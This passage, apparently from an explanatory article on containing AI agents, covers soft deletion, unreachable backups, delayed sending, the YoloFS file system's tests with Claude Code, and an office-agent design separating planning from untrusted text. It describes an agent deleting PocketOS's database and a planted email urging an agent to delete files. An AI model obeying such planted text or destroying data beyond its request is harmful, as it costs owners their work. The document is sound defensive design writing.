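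With *soft deletion*, the delete tool moves a file to a holding area, and the storage system erases it after a set period. This works only if the agent can't empty the holding area or shorten the period. The delay also has to apply to every way of requesting a deletion. Railway's delay didn't apply to the request PocketOS's agent used to delete the database. Soft deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites a file, so the storage system also has to keep earlier versions.

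A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't change it. Many developers rely on git, but Zhong and colleagues point out that git stores a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Git also doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It is safer to copy the files to a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read, and copies of this kind saved PocketOS's data.

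If the office firm makes a copy every night, the department can still lose up to a day's work in an accident. The firm also has to keep old copies long enough for someone to notice the damage. If it keeps them for 30 days and an employee discovers after six weeks that the agent changed a figure in the budget, every remaining copy has the wrong figure.

*Delayed sending* gives people a chance to stop an email. The mail system might hold each message from the agent for ten minutes, during which the employee can cancel it. This helps only if she checks the held messages. If she checks half of them and recognises four out of five of the harmful ones she sees, she stops 40 per cent of the harmful messages. The agent must not be able to release a message early. The delay also makes urgent messages arrive late.

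### How YoloFS holds and reverses changes

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, combines several of these ideas. It sits between the agent's commands and the computer's normal file system, so it can record what a command does to files regardless of how the command is worded.

When an agent changes, creates or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent works with the changed version. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

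YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of what changed. If the agent finds that a routine build has deleted the source code, it can go back to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

A snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. Each file or folder can have one of five rules: allow everything, ask before any access, ask before changes, allow reading only, or deny access. A folder's rule applies to its contents unless they have a more specific rule. If a build script tries to read a private key in the user's home directory, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user to allow or refuse access to that file. She can also apply her answer to later attempts. If she doesn't reply in time, YoloFS refuses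 access.

#### Tests on hidden damage

The researchers wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. A code formatter deletes documentation, for example, and a packaging command deletes the source code. Some scripts were easy to read, while others hid the damage behind several other scripts or in a compiled program. The researchers gave the agent no extra instructions to look for damage.

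Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three because they seemed to fit the request. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal.

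YoloFS still held the changes in those three tasks, so a user could have rejected them. A program played the user, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would have rejected the changes. Because the test had only 11 tasks, the agent's true rate of self-correction on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 39 to 94 per cent.

The tasks also suited self-correction because the damage surprised the agent. An agent that misunderstands a request or follows planted text expects the result it gets. If the office agent mistook the final budget for a draft and deleted it, a summary listing that file among the deletions would match its plan. In those cases, the user's final review matters more than the agent's.

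#### Tests on routine work

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. The number of user responses needed fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Inside the project folder, it fell from 0.8 to zero, because YoloFS can undo changes there, so the user doesn't need to approve them first. Codex also needed 0.4 responses per task and completed every task.

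The test favours YoloFS in two ways. It counts permission requests as responses, but not the review at the end of a session. The researchers also told all the agents to use shell commands, which Claude Code usually asks the user to approve. The reduction in responses may therefore be smaller in ordinary use, although one review of the results probably takes less effort than many separate approvals.

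YoloFS hardly slowed the computer down. In a test building the Linux kernel, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. YoloFS runs only on Linux, and it protects files only until the user commits the changes, after which she needs a backup.

### What nobody can undo

Once an agent has read a file, the file's contents are in the agent's context, and the harness may already have sent them to the company that runs the model. If the file contains a password, the owner can change it so that the old one stops working, but there is no similar remedy for a medical record or the details of an unannounced merger. The only reliable protection is to keep the agent from reading files that contain sensitive information.

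Delayed sending helps only until the email is sent. After that, the employee can send a correction, but colleagues may already have acted on the wrong figures.

The outside service, not the agent's owner, decides whether a request can be reversed. A shop may refund an order, and a cloud company may hold a deleted database for 48 hours. YoloFS would not have held the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because the request changed nothing on the local computer. It might have asked the user before the agent read the token, depending on where the file containing it was and which rules applied. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems, like YoloFS, show the effects of an action, make it reversible where possible, and ask the user first where it isn't.

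An agent's owner should sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse them. The agent can take reversible actions freely and the user can review them later, which saves the user's attention for the few that are irreversible.

### A safer office agent

The firm can now replace the office agent's delete tool with one that moves files to a holding folder, where they stay for 30 days. The agent gets its own account, which can read the shared folder but can move files only out of the drafts subfolder. The agent can't edit files or empty the holding folder. Every night, a separate system copies the shared folder to storage that the agent can't access, and keeps the copies for a year.

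When the employee asks the agent to clear out last year's budget drafts and tell the team, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a plan. It receives no emails, file names or file contents.
2. A quarantined model reads one file at a time and answers only whether it is a draft from last year.
3. The harness shows the employee a single list of the files it will move, with their names and dates, and notes that she can restore them for 30 days.
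4. Once she approves, the harness moves the files and prepares a short message to the team.
5. The mail system holds the message for ten minutes before sending it.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarize their mail, and an email from a stranger tells the agent to delete the budget folder. The agent can't delete it, because the plan made from the employee's request only reads mail and the harness turns off the other tools for that session. The email could still make the agent distort the summary or leave out an urgent message, so the employee should have links to the original emails.

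An honest mistake is still possible. Suppose a colleague saved the final budget among the drafts as "budget v7" or something similar. The quarantined model classifies it as a draft, and the employee overlooks it in a list of 41 files. The harness moves it to the holding folder. When someone looks for it the following week, the department restores it from there in a few minutes.

With the new design, the employee can no longer have the agent do whatever her manager asks in his latest email, because the privileged model can't read the email. She has to read it and make the request herself. This is less convenient, but it prevents attacks like the one on Comet.

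The savings depend on how quickly people notice a missing file. Suppose the department notices 90 per cent of wrongly removed files within 30 days and spends £50 of staff time on each, while the other 10 per cent still cost £2,000 each because nobody can tell which backup to use. The average loss is then 0.9 × £50 + 0.1 × £2,000, or £245. If the agent's own error rate is 0.1 per cent and planted text adds almost no risk, the expected loss is about 25 pence per run, compared with £4 for the original design. These figures are again invented, and they leave out harm from mistaken emails.

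In this example, adopting only the holding folder would reduce the expected loss to 49 pence, while only keeping planted text out of the plan would reduce it to £2. A firm that has time for one change should therefore start with recovery, unless its agent mostly takes actions that nobody can reverse.

| Measure | Effect on planted text | Effect on honest error | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out a tool | Prevents damage through that tool | Prevents damage through that tool | The agent can't do tasks that need it |
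| Narrower credentials | Limits damage to what the credentials cover | Limits damage to what the credentials cover | Setup work, and failed tasks when the limits are too strict |
| Limit on the number of actions | Slows mass damage | Slows mass damage | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
| Separating the plan from untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Prevents new actions, but the text may still affect their inputs | Little or none, and may hide warnings from the planner | 13 to 22 percentage points fewer completed tasks in one set of tests |
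| Soft deletion | Makes deletions reversible for a set period | Makes deletions reversible for a set period | Storage, and unwanted data stays longer |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Restore files up to the last copy | Restore files up to the last copy | Storage, and the loss of recent work |
| Delayed sending | Helps if someone checks the message in time | Helps if someone checks the message in time | Slower email |
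| Holding changes until the user commits them, as in YoloFS | Lets the user reject changes to files | Lets the user reject them, and the agent can undo surprises | A review at the end of each session, and no protection for outside services |
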